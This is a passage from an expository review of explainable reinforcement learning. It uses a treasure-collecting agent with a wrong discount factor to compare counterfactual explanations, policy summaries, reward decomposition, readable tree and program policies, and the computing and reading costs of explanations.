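Another approach is to ask what would have to change for the agent to choose the long corridor. To answer such questions, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, take a game screen and an action the agent did not choose, and generate a similar screen on which it would choose that action. In an example from *Space Invaders*, the agent moves left and shoots, but it moves right when one enemy is removed from the screen.

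The method first records 25 million steps of the trained agent's play and uses them to train several networks that can redraw the game. One network compresses a screen into 16 numbers that contain as little information as possible about the agent's action. Another rebuilds the screen from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so it has to rely on the probabilities to draw whatever affects the action. To explain a decision, the method starts from the representation of the screen in the second-to-last layer of the agent's network and searches for a nearby one that makes the other action more likely. The network that rebuilds screens then uses the new probabilities to draw a screen. The method therefore needs recorded play and access to the agent's inner layers, but no simulator once the recording is done.

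The parts of these pictures that stay the same can also be informative. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which generates counterfactual screens with a different kind of image network, includes a *Space Invaders* agent that cannot see its own laser cannon. Neither this method nor Olson and colleagues' moved the cannon, even when the requested action was the complete opposite of the agent's choice.

At the fork, at least two changes would send the agent down the long corridor. The small treasure could be removed, since 0.024 is still better than nothing, or the large treasure could be moved to within two steps, where it is worth 0.9. A picture of the second change would help the developer much more than a picture of the first, because distance would matter far less to an agent with clipped rewards. But she can't choose which one she gets, because the search looks for the smallest change in the agent's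 internal representation, which may not be a change a person would call small.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that researchers had seldom applied counterfactual explanations to agents, and Saulières still describes them as under-represented in 2026. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues present a newer method for agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. They train a second world model on the same stored experience in reverse order, so that it predicts what came before. A user names the action they wanted the agent to take, the forward model predicts the result, and the reverse model generates the scene that should have preceded it. They designed the method for end users who cannot retrain an agent but can rearrange its surroundings.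 At the fork, it might generate a corridor with a nearer treasure, and the user could then move the treasure. The reverse model trains alongside the agent, so a developer has to plan for it in advance.

Another approach changes the agent's action and leaves the scene as it is. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a method that needs a simulator that can save and reload a situation. At each step of a run, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its own policy again for a few more steps, and records the result. It then reloads the original situation and continues with the action the agent preferred. The user sees the two futures side by side. In the paper's tests, on a simulated motorway, each alternative lasted seven steps.

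Seven-step clips are long enough to show both outcomes at the fork. One clip would show the agent collecting the treasure worth 1, and the other would show it walking down the long corridor to the treasure worth 10, so it would be obvious that the agent had made a poor choice. If the clips lasted only four steps, the second would show the agent in an empty corridor, and the choice would look sensible. The clips would be the same for all four faults, so COViz would show that there was a problem but not what caused it.

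She might also have to ask for this pair of clips herself. COViz automatically selects the pairs whose last situations differ most in the agent's estimated value. Both clips from the fork end when the episode is over and there is no reward left to earn, so the difference is zero.

### Choosing what to watch

A developer can't watch thousands of episodes, so policy summaries select a few moments for her. HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018 on which many later ones build, runs the agent and scores every situation it meets:

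importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

A high score means that, by the agent's estimates, the choice of action matters a great deal. The method then shows short clips around the highest-scoring moments. It needs the Q-values and either a simulator or recorded play, but the simulator doesn't have to be able to return to earlier situations.

This measure relies on the agent's own estimates, so it can mislead when the agent is wrong. With the correct discount factor, the fork would score 9.51 − 0.99 = 8.52, making it a strong candidate for any summary. With a discount factor of 0.3, it scores 0.28. A fork between the small treasure and an empty corridor scores 0.30, so the measure ranks a decision that loses the agent nine points of treasure slightly below one it could hardly get wrong.

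If the large treasure is two steps away, the score is 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6, and the agent makes the right choice. At three steps, the Q-values are 0.27 and 0.30, so the agent makes the wrong choice and the score is only 0.03. A short summary would therefore tend to show the agent collecting large treasures and leave out the cases where it narrowly fails to. If the summary had room for more clips, the developer might see both the two-step and the five-step forks and notice that the agent's choice depends on distance. That would bring her close to the answer, but only by luck, because the method isn't designed to find mistakes.

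### Looking ahead

Some methods describe the future that the agent expects by unpacking the Q-value into its parts.

Reward decomposition splits an action's estimated value by the source of the reward. Amitai and colleagues describe a network with shared earlier layers and a separate set of outputs for each kind of reward, such as driving fast or changing lanes. A bar chart then compares the parts for two actions. The method requires a reward that divides into meaningful parts and a network designed or retrained to keep them separate. At the fork, each corridor contains only one reward, so the chart would have one bar of 0.3 and one of 0.024. The second bar is surprisingly short for a treasure worth 10, but a developer would have to know how far away the treasure was to work out why.

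A reward forecast splits the Q-value by time step. Towers, Du and colleagues, who gave the example of the drone and the coins, change the network's output from one number per action to a list. The first entry is the reward expected at the next step, the second is the reward expected one step later, and so on, with the last entry covering all later rewards. The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value. Training works much as it does for a DQN. After each step, the target for the first entry is the reward that just arrived, and the targets for the others are the entries predicted for the next situation, moved along by one place and multiplied by the discount factor. An ordinary DQN doesn't output this list, so the developer needs the agent's weights and has to train it further. She then has to check that the altered copy still behaves like the original agent.

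Of the methods here, this one comes closest to identifying the fault, since the developer can work out the 0.3 from the entry of 0.024 at the fifth step. Even without the arithmetic, she would see that the agent expects a reward at the right time but gives it very little value, which makes poor exploration and poor perception unlikely causes. However, she has to train the copy with the original discount factor, because if she sets it to 0.99, the copy will learn different values and the evidence will disappear.

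The list must also be long enough. With only three entries, the 0.024 would fall into the final catch-all entry, and she could no longer tell how many steps of delay had reduced it.

### What happened in training

A method can also show what happened the last time the agent was in a similar situation, instead of predicting the future. This mainly requires a large store of recorded experience. Olson and colleagues built such a search as a baseline to compare with their generated screens. They stored 25 million steps of play, along with the agent's internal representation of each one. Given a new screen, they looked among the steps where the agent had taken a different action and picked the one with the closest representation. They showed only that frame, but playing the recording from there would show what followed. The advantage of recordings is that every frame is a real game screen. However,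 even with 25 million steps, the closest match was not always very close.

In the fork example, the timing of the recordings matters a great deal. The finished agent always takes the small treasure, so recordings of it show nothing else at the fork. Recordings from early in training, when the agent was still trying actions at random, might include a run down the long corridor to the treasure worth 10. Such a video would rule out the possibility that the agent never found that treasure, and would leave the developer wondering why it had learned so little from the experience. If no such video existed, she would have good reason to suspect that the agent had explored too little.

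Training-data attribution measures influence instead of similarity. Rachum and colleagues describe a 2025 method that calculates, for each training record, the direction in which learning from it pushed the network's weights. The method compares this with the direction that would strengthen whatever the developer wants to explain, and records that pushed the same way get high scores. It needs both the weights and the stored training data. At the fork, the top-scoring records would probably be episodes in which the agent took the small treasure and received its reward, which is accurate but unsurprising. The low scores would be more interesting, because they would show that the episodes with the large treasure had hardly any influence on the choice at the fork.

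### Asking questions

In all the methods so far, the designer decides what kind of thing the user sees, but query tools leave more of that choice to the user. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users describe the clips they want by choosing from menus how a clip starts, how it ends and what happens in between. For example, they can ask for clips in which a car begins in lane 1 behind another car and finishes in lane 4. The system translates these choices into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. It then converts the formula into a simple machine that checks recorded clips one by one, and plays those that match. It needs a library of recordings but not the agent's weights or Q-values. An expert must decide in advance which properties the menus will offer. The menus for the motorway simulation allow 30,000 different queries, and those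 for the game *Frogger* allow almost 11 billion.

With such a tool, a developer could ask for clips that start at a fork with the large treasure two steps away and end with the agent taking it. She would find many, but none if she changed the distance to three steps. This pattern distinguishes a low discount factor from clipped rewards, and no other method here would show it as clearly. But she would find it only if the menus included distance to the treasure and she thought to vary it, which would mean she already partly suspected the discount factor.

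*BXRL* mainly contributes a way to ask about an agent's habits instead of single events. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays the same song, *The Final Countdown*, in response to one request in ten. Each choice of the song is fine on its own, and only the repetition needs explaining. They propose that the user define a behaviour as a number calculated from the policy's action probabilities over a fixed set of observations. For the treasure agent, this number could be the average probability of choosing the small treasure at forks where the large one is at least three steps away. The developer could then ask which features or training records make that number high. They describe how to adapt three existing methods, including Shapley values and training-data attribution, to such questions, but they did not build a working version.

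### Explanations in words

Many people would prefer a sentence to a heat map, and the simplest way to produce one is to fill in a template. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) train an extra network for each source of reward while the agent is learning. Each network estimates how strongly its source, such as a goal or a dangerous staircase, affects every situation. When a user asks why the agent didn't go up, the system simulates the agent's route and the user's route and averages each source's influence along both. If the staircase has more influence on the upper route, a template produces a sentence about being afraid of falling down the stairs. The template's writer chose the wording about fear, but the comparison uses networks that learned from the same experience as the agent. The method needs a simulator or a world model,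 and developers have to set it up before training.

It could contradict the agent's choice at the fork. Suppose the developer counts both treasures as one source of reward and trains the extra network with the same discount factor of 0.3. The influence of treasure grows steeply as the agent nears the end of the long corridor, so it averages about 0.9 along that route and only 0.3 along the short one. The sentence would present the long corridor as the better route for treasure, although the agent had just chosen the short one. A careful developer would take the contradiction as evidence of a fault, but an end user would probably just be confused.

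Other systems generate free text. An older method, rationale generation, imitates human explanations, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues point out that these explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful to the agent's reasoning. Generated text can give the wrong reason for an action, as with the car that supposedly sped up for a traffic light.

A large language model writes much more fluently, but its explanation depends on the information it is given about the agent. From a recording of the agent's moves, it could list a low discount factor among several possible causes, as an experienced colleague could, but it could not tell which was responsible. Given the reward forecast, the distance and the true value of the treasure, it could calculate the figure of 0.3. The 2026 studies in which language models read a network's weights as text, such as *Same Fix, Different Weights*, try a more direct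 approach. Finding this fault that way would be hard, because the discount factor influenced all of the weights but is not stored in any of them.

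## What is given up when the policy itself is made readable?

Instead of trying to explain her network, a developer could also replace it with a policy she can read. Suppose the treasure agent receives a short list of numbers instead of a picture, and one of them is the distance to the large treasure. When the small treasure is one step away, the agent goes for the large treasure if it is at most two steps away and otherwise takes the small one. A decision tree could express this rule with one yes-or-no test. The developer would see from the tree how much distance matters, whereas with a query tool she would have to think to ask about it.

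The discount factor doesn't appear in the rule, but she could repair the agent without finding it. At the correct value of 0.99, the large treasure is worth the walk from up to 230 steps away, so she could change the 2 in the tree to 230 and deploy the edited tree. Nobody could make that edit by hand in a network with 680,000 weights.

The usual objection is that a policy simple enough to read will perform worse.

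### Copying a network into a tree

Trees are hard to train by reinforcement. Networks learn through many tiny adjustments, but a tiny change to a tree's test usually has no effect, and a slightly larger one can send the agent down a different branch. Most methods therefore train a network first and copy it. The best known is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It works as follows:

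1. Run the trained network for several episodes and record each situation along with the action the network takes.
2. Give each situation a weight equal to the network's highest Q-value there minus its lowest.
3. Draw a sample of the records in proportion to these weights, and fit a decision tree to it with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the tree, record the situations it reaches, and label each one with the action the network would have taken.
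5. Add these to the earlier records and repeat from step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Step 4 is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network does not, and so reaches situations that the network never visits. A tree trained only on the network's episodes would have no examples of what to do there. An older method, DAGGER, already included this step, and VIPER's main addition is the weighting. The weight is the same number that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips, and it measures how much reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action. With this weighting, the tree can use its tests on the important decisions and get unimportant ones wrong. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and final actions) to reach the perfect score of 21, and DAGGER needed 7,967.

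The weights come from the network's Q-values, so errors in the Q-values carry over to the weights. At the fork, with a discount factor of 0.3, the weight is 0.6 when the large treasure is two steps away and 0.03 when it is three steps away. If forks at two, three, four and five steps are equally common, fewer than 3 percent of the sampled forks will have the treasure at three steps. A small sample might contain none, and the fitting algorithm would then place the dividing line between two and four steps. If the line fell at three and a half, the tree would collect a treasure worth 10, three steps away, that the network passes up.

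### Which policy is she reading?

That tree would be a better policy than the network but would describe the network incorrectly, so a developer who kept the network and used the tree to explain it would be misled about forks at three steps. A developer who deployed the tree instead would be reading exactly the policy that runs.

Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played a simplified version of Pong into a decision tree with 31 nodes, which also scored perfectly in ordinary play. They then used a theorem prover and found that the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and sometimes missed. The original network did not fail in this case, so anyone reading the tree as an account of the network would have looked for a fault that wasn't there. But they planned to use the tree itself, so they added one test at the top and proved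 that the repaired version never loses. They could not say whether the network had faults of its own.

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to produce policies that a computer can check, which is easier than producing policies that a person can read. For the 769-node Pong tree, a computer took under three seconds to find how much a given situation could change before the tree chose a different action. For a network with the same inputs, four such checks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and a fifth had not finished after an hour. Faster checking is a good reason to prefer the tree, but few people could keep all 769 nodes in mind.

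Smaller copies are easier to read but can perform very poorly. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), Marton, Grams and colleagues trained networks on five control tasks and copied them into trees. On the task of swinging a pendulum upright, where the best possible score is close to 0, the network scored -191 and a tree five levels deep scored -1,251. A developer who used that tree to understand the network would be studying a policy that fails at a task the network does well. A tree eight levels deep still scored only -854, and trees of that depth averaged 292 nodes across the tasks.

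### Training the tree itself

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, avoids the copying step by training the tree directly. It starts with a full tree seven levels deep, in which adjustable numbers set the feature and threshold each test uses. When the agent acts, every test gives a hard yes or no. To calculate how to adjust the numbers, the training algorithm treats this hard step as smooth, which lets it use the same procedure as for a network. A neural network still estimates returns during training, but the finished policy does not need it. Removing redundant branches left trees with an average of about 50 nodes.

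On the cart-pole task, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the directly trained tree matched the network's perfect score of 500. On the pendulum, the tree scored -323, much better than the copied trees. On Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, it scored -57 while the network scored 241. The copied trees scored -197 and -150, so imperfect copying explains less than half of their shortfall from the network.

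The rest of the lost performance could be due to the trees' small size or to the methods for training them. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance, and *SPOT* (2025) calls the search for good tree policies notoriously difficult. There may be an undiscovered 50-node tree that lands the spacecraft well.

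Marton and colleagues also showed what a developer can learn from a small tree. They trained one in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent reached the goal every time, but its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. They retrained it on random layouts, and the new tree recognised the goal. Neural networks had the same fault, but a developer would have needed a well-chosen test to find it in them. However, the grid world's designers built it to provoke such faults, and the people who found this one had also invented the method.

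### Policies written as programs

A program can do things that a small tree cannot, such as adding up recent sensor readings. For *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for programs that could drive a simulated racing car. The program that controls the accelerator adjusts the engine speed towards 0.44 (in the simulator's scaled units) if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and towards 0.40 otherwise. It calculates the adjustment with a PID controller, a standard engineering formula that combines the current error, the sum of recent errors and the error's rate of change. It uses two of the car's 29 sensors. An engineer could understand this program quickly, although Verma and colleagues did not test this.

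The method for finding the programs is much like VIPER's method for finding trees. It trains a network and then searches for a program that acts like it. A person also has to write a template that limits which programs the search considers. Without the template, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap.

The programs were slower than the networks. On the easier training track, the program took 62 seconds per lap and the network took 54. On the harder track, Aalborg, the program took 2 minutes 39 seconds, 45 percent longer than the network's 1 minute 50. But on four tracks that neither had driven before, the programs finished and the networks always crashed. Results like this have led many researchers to conclude that readable policies cope better with new situations.

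In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues suspected that the programs had completed the unseen tracks because they drove slowly. They retrained the networks with half as much reward for speed. Of the networks that learned to complete their training track, 69 to 100 percent also completed each unseen track. However, only 13 of 30 networks learned the easier training track, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. The successful ones averaged 2 minutes 24 seconds on Aalborg, which is closer to the program's time than to the original network's. Much of the program's apparent loss of speed may therefore come from driving carefully, which slows a network too.

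Finding a good program can take a lot of computing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* that leading methods need tens of millions of interactions between candidate programs and the simulator. Their own method needs fewer because a language model writes the first candidates, which a search procedure then improves. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, avoid the search by translating a trained network directly into nested if-statements. This works because each unit in such a network is either on or off. But ten units can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, and each test involves a weighted sum of inputs, so only a very small network produces a readable program.

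### What does readability cost?

Comparing different kinds of policy requires a common measure of readability. Tests on people are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues measured readability without them in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). They took existing networks for 16 tasks (eight control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games) and copied them into 15 classes of simpler policy: linear formulas, four sizes of small network, five sizes of ordinary tree, and five sizes of oblique tree, in which one test can combine several features. This produced about 40,000 policies, 35,000 of them for the control tasks.

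They then rewrote the best policies as plain Python, with every calculation spelled out and no loops, and measured readability in two ways. They used the time the computer took to choose an action as a proxy for the effort a person would need to work out one action by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. The two measures can rank policies differently because choosing an action with a tree involves only one path through it. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with the same number of parameters when measured by size.

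On Lunar Lander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and a small network offered the best compromise. On Pong, a tree did best, and the most complicated policies failed to solve the game. On Seaquest, an Atari game in which each observation contained 180 numbers, none of the copies reached the target score. No class of policy was best on every task. The reward lost by making a policy readable therefore depends on the task, and sometimes none is lost.

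I put more weight on the scores than on the readability figures. Kohler and colleagues checked that their measures agreed with earlier user studies, but they did not ask anyone to read these policies. A person might take longer to test an obscure feature than one called "distance to large treasure", but a computer does not. "Solved" is also a partly subjective label, because they set some thresholds by their own judgement. They counted the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, as solved at 3,000 points. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), Ringer and Tokic report 8,898 for a network trained with the same algorithm.

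Ringer and Tokic copied networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves (final actions), then pruned the trees, checking the score after each cut. The table shows some of their results alongside those of the other studies. Higher scores are better, but the studies used different networks and sometimes different versions of a task, so each tree should be compared only with the network in its own row.

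| Task | Study | Size of tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Pong, from object positions | Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Lunar Lander | Marton and colleagues | about 50 nodes (average over tasks) | -57 | 241 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous thrust | Ringer and Tokic | 32 leaves | 206 | 262 |
| Half-cheetah | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
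| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d, a walking robot | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |

On cart-pole, a developer gives up nothing by making the policy readable, since a three-node tree makes only one test. On Pong, a 127-node tree scores 20, and reaching the maximum of 21 takes another 642 nodes. A developer who wants to understand the policy would do well to accept the lower score.

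Neither half-cheetah tree is readable, but the two rows show how much the percentage of the score a tree keeps depends on the network used for comparison. The tree with 9,757 nodes kept 96 percent of a mediocre network's score. The smaller tree kept only 56 percent of a stronger network's score and still scored higher than the larger tree.

The Lunar Lander results are harder to reconcile. Ringer and Tokic's tree with 32 leaves scored just over 200, the usual mark for solving the task, while Marton and colleagues' tree did far worse at a similar size. Some of the difference may come from the tests inside the trees. Marton and colleagues point out that the copying method Ringer and Tokic used can combine several features in one test, which makes a tree shorter but each test harder to understand. Luck may also have played a part. The trees with 31 and 33 leaves scored 168 and 194, all three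 scores varied widely between episodes, and the best of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

### Pictures and long lists

None of the policies in the table takes images as input. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, and Kohler and colleagues used lists of objects for all their Atari games. Verma and colleagues left image inputs to future work. A DQN takes in 28,224 pixel values, and a tree that tested whether individual pixels were brighter than a threshold would be as hard to understand as a network.

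A separate component has to turn the picture into a list of objects for the tree, and on a real robot that would usually be another neural network. The unreadable part is then the object detector instead of the policy. If the treasure agent took the small treasure because its detector could not distinguish the large one from the wall, the tree would still look sensible.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of using readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. The evidence here supports her where a small tree scores as well as a network. In those cases, a developer who chooses the network gains little and gives up an exact account of her policy, the ability to edit it and a much easier way to prove that it is safe. Rudin's argument does not require developers to accept a readable policy for a walking robot that performs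 half as well as a network.

Critics are right that readable policies suit only some tasks. The clearest successes are on tasks with few inputs, and the trees for simulated robots were large and performed much worse than good networks. One compromise is to put a linear formula in each leaf, and researchers have used such trees to approximate a network that docks a simulated ship. But a tree used this way can misdescribe what the agent will do, because it only approximates the network, so it loses the main advantage of a readable policy.

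### Splitting the reward instead

A developer who needs the performance of a network can keep it and use reward decomposition to make its Q-values more informative. The agent adds up its Q-values for the separate sources of reward to choose an action:

Q(situation, action) = Q₁(situation, action) + Q₂(situation, action) + …

When an agent always takes the action with the highest total, these parts determine its choice rather than approximate it afterwards. But the network that produces them is still unreadable.

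Training the parts correctly takes some care. After each step, the target for each part is the reward just received from that source plus γ times the same part's value for the next action. In an older method, each part used whichever next action was best for that part alone. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, shows this method failing in a grid world, where an agent standing next to a treasure kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Walking into the wall had a high Q-value for gold because that value was calculated as if the agent would collect some gold afterwards, which it never did. Using the same next action for every part, the one with the highest total value, fixes this. The paper proves that the parts then converge to the correct values when they are stored in a table, but it has only experiments for neural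 networks.

With ten sources of reward, a chart of all the parts is tiring to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also compute the smallest set of the chosen action's advantages that outweighs all its disadvantages. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports tests of charts of the parts on users.

Many simulators already calculate their reward as a sum of meaningful parts, so splitting it is often easy, but the developer has to do so before training starts. The effect on performance seems to be small if the developer implements the method well. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues at Sony AI tested it on eight control tasks. The simplest version did clearly worse than an ordinary agent, but after two corrections to the training procedure it did about as well, and much better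 on one task. Having more parts can also require more computing. The robot in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) had a separate network for each part.

A large part may not affect the decision, since it might be equally large for every action. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a source's influence by how much the agent's action would shift without it. At the fork, the large treasure has no influence, because the agent would take the small one anyway. The developer can also calculate how heavily the agent would have to weight the large treasure to choose it. Its part is 0.024 and the small treasure's is 0.3, so the agent would have to weight it more than twelve times as heavily. Since the large treasure is worth ten times as much as the small one, this strongly suggests that something is wrong.

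It doesn't show what is wrong, though. The same two values could come from an agent with the correct discount factor of 0.99 but badly scaled rewards. If a coding mistake had turned the rewards of 1 and 10 into 0.303 and 0.0256, the two values would again be 0.3 and 0.024. Towers and colleagues' reward forecast would not distinguish these two faults either, because its entries are already discounted and the fifth would be 0.024 in both cases.

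The developer could tell whether the discount factor or the reward scaling was the cause by moving the large treasure to two steps away. Its part of the Q-value would rise to 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.3, but would stay at about 0.025 with badly scaled rewards. She could also list the expected rewards before discounting. The large treasure would appear as 10 at the fifth step if the discount factor was the cause, and as 0.0256 if the scaling was. In a task with many rewards, she would want to see the source and timing of each one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes how to split a Q-value both ways at once.

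## What does an explanation cost a developer, and what are the alternatives?

A reward forecast could point a developer towards the wrong discount factor, but only after she had changed her agent's network and retrained it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes and what else she could do with the time. Researchers have written little about this. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) sorts 58 papers on the open problems of explainable AI by subject and lists only one under the economics of explanations.

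### Seven costs and three missing ones

Saeed and Omlin list seven categories of cost, taken from *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020). That paper is about when the law should require operators to explain their algorithms' decisions, so some of the costs fall on companies or on society. The last column of the table applies the categories to a developer looking for a fault in her agent.

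| Cost | Example from Beaudouin and colleagues | Does it fall on the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the explanation | No single approach suits every application | Yes |
| Lower accuracy | Banks hold back better detectors of criminal money, partly because they are hard to explain | Yes, if she swaps the network for a worse but readable policy |
| Creating and storing logs | A self-driving car's recorder might hold only the last three hours | Yes, but she needs many of the logs anyway |
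| Loss of trade secrets | An authority forces a company to disclose its source code | Only if the explanation leaves the company |
| Conflict with security and privacy | Criminals learn how to avoid a fraud detector | Sometimes |
| Less freedom in later decisions | Someone who gives a reason may have to apply the same rule next time | No |
| Slower innovation | Explanation requirements delay a new product | Yes, as lost development time |

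Explanations can expose trade secrets and weaken security mainly when people outside the team see them. If a company publishes its explanations, attackers and competitors can read them, a risk that *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) raises for generative systems. Privacy can be a problem even within the team, because a recommender system's logs describe its users and a car's recordings show people in the street. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that privacy law generally requires companies to delete personal data soon after using it. A developer, however, would like to keep the data in case a fault turns up later.

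The list has no category for the computing needed to produce explanations, the time people spend reading them or the work of checking that they are correct. For a developer, these three probably matter more than trade secrets do. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, does count computing, along with the labour of building the explanation software and the energy to run it. He adds that cloud providers mostly charge by the amount of computation, so some people may be unable to afford an explanation that would be worth its price.

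### Computing time

The time needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each added feature, because the calculation needs the agent's output for every combination of known and hidden features. With 20 features there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one millisecond each, explaining a single decision takes about 17 minutes. With 30 features it takes 12 days, and with 36 it takes more than two years.

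One millisecond is also a low estimate, because each of these outputs is an average over many situations. If each average took 100 network runs of one millisecond, the explanation with 20 features would take 29 hours instead of 17 minutes.

Saliency maps take much less computation. A DQN's screen measures 84 by 84 pixels, and probing it every five pixels gives 17 positions along each side. One map therefore takes 17 × 17, or 289, network runs, which is about 0.3 seconds at a millisecond per run. Mapping every frame of a 10,000-frame recording would take 48 minutes. A graphics processor can shorten this by processing many altered screens at once.

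The developer also has to choose how far apart to probe, how large an area to blur, and how strongly to blur it. Probing every ten pixels takes only 81 runs but could miss a small object, while probing every two pixels takes 1,764 runs. Other methods need similar choices, and a bad choice can hide the fault, as a clip of only four steps would at the fork.

### Cheaper Shapley values

Beechey and Şimşek's two-network method, FastSVERL, replaces most of the exact calculation with training. They tested it on large versions of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with 24, 30 and 36 features. Training both networks took 1.8 to 2.1 million updates (small adjustments to the weights), and the larger versions did not consistently need more. An exact calculation would need 4,096 times as many combinations for 36 features as for 24.

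Beechey and Şimşek report the amount of training in updates, not hours. If an update took two milliseconds, training for the version with 36 features would take about an hour. After that, a single run of the second network would give the Shapley values for any decision. The method is therefore a very good choice for explaining thousands of decisions, but a poor one for explaining a single decision about a small problem.

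The approximation introduces errors that are hard to measure. On a small version of Mastermind with eight features, Beechey and Şimşek could compare the networks' outputs with exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. That still allows a typical error of almost 0.1. At the fork, the large treasure's Shapley value for the choice of corridor was −0.06, so an error of that size could make it positive. In the larger versions, they could show that training converged, but not that the resulting values were correct. The second network learns from the first one's estimates, so it can reproduce the first one's errors exactly.

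They also tested a shortcut that leaves out the first network. At each update, it picks one random situation that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability there as an estimate of the average. The estimates are noisy but correct on average, and the noise largely cancels out over many updates. On the small version of Mastermind, the shortcut halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact averages.

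A developer might want explanations while the agent is learning, so that she can stop a bad run early. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the explanाations' error rose sharply while the agent was improving fastest, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low. Explanations during training may therefore need many more updates than the training itself.

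### Setting up, reading and checking

A developer can add a saliency map to a finished agent with a few lines of code, but reward decomposition has to be in place before training starts. Comparing the outcomes of two actions requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. If the simulator can't do this, adding the feature could take longer than all the computation.

It is hard to say how many hours such work takes. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues noted in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) that there was little data on what it costs to make AI systems generate explanations. Counts of network runs and training updates leave out the time a developer spends adapting someone else's code to her own agent.

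Reading explanations also takes time. At 10 seconds each, 1,000 explanations take nearly three hours. A developer would normally read a sample, but a small sample can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one decision in a hundred, 30 random explanations have only a 26 percent chance of including an example. For a 95 percent chance, she would need to read about 300, which would take 50 minutes. Even then, she might not recognise the fault.

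Ten seconds may be too little time for a complicated explanation. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier review of 25 papers, which concluded that explanations of agents gave people too much information. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies of other kinds of machine learning in which end users found explanations distracting, time-consuming and mentally demanding.

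Lai and colleagues tried to reduce this burden by showing only part of each explanation. In two experiments, with 118 and 161 participants, people judged the sentiment of reviews with help from an AI system. The explanations emphasised the words people would consider relevant. This improved the participants' decisions and made them less likely to follow the system when it was wrong. But participants who had to identify the relevant words themselves reported a heavier workload overall.

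This kind of filter could hinder debugging, because a developer who sees only the features she considers relevant will not discover that her agent relies on an irrelevant one. Lai and colleagues also propose a filter that prioritizes unusual features, which would suit her better, but they tested only filtering by relevance.

The developer then has to check that the explanation is right, which can take far longer than producing it. Suppose she hides whatever a saliency map marks as important and measures how much worse the agent plays over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. She needs a new map at every step, which takes 28.9 million network runs in total, or about eight hours at one millisecond each, compared with 0.3 seconds for the single map she started with.

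Some checks take less work. In a Mastermind example with 36 features, Beechey and Şimşek found that the rows of the board the agent had not used yet had Shapley values close to zero, as they should, since those rows held no information about the hidden code. A developer can run the same check on any feature she knows to be irrelevant. If the check fails, she can skip reading the other values, but passing does not prove that they are right.

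### What developers do instead

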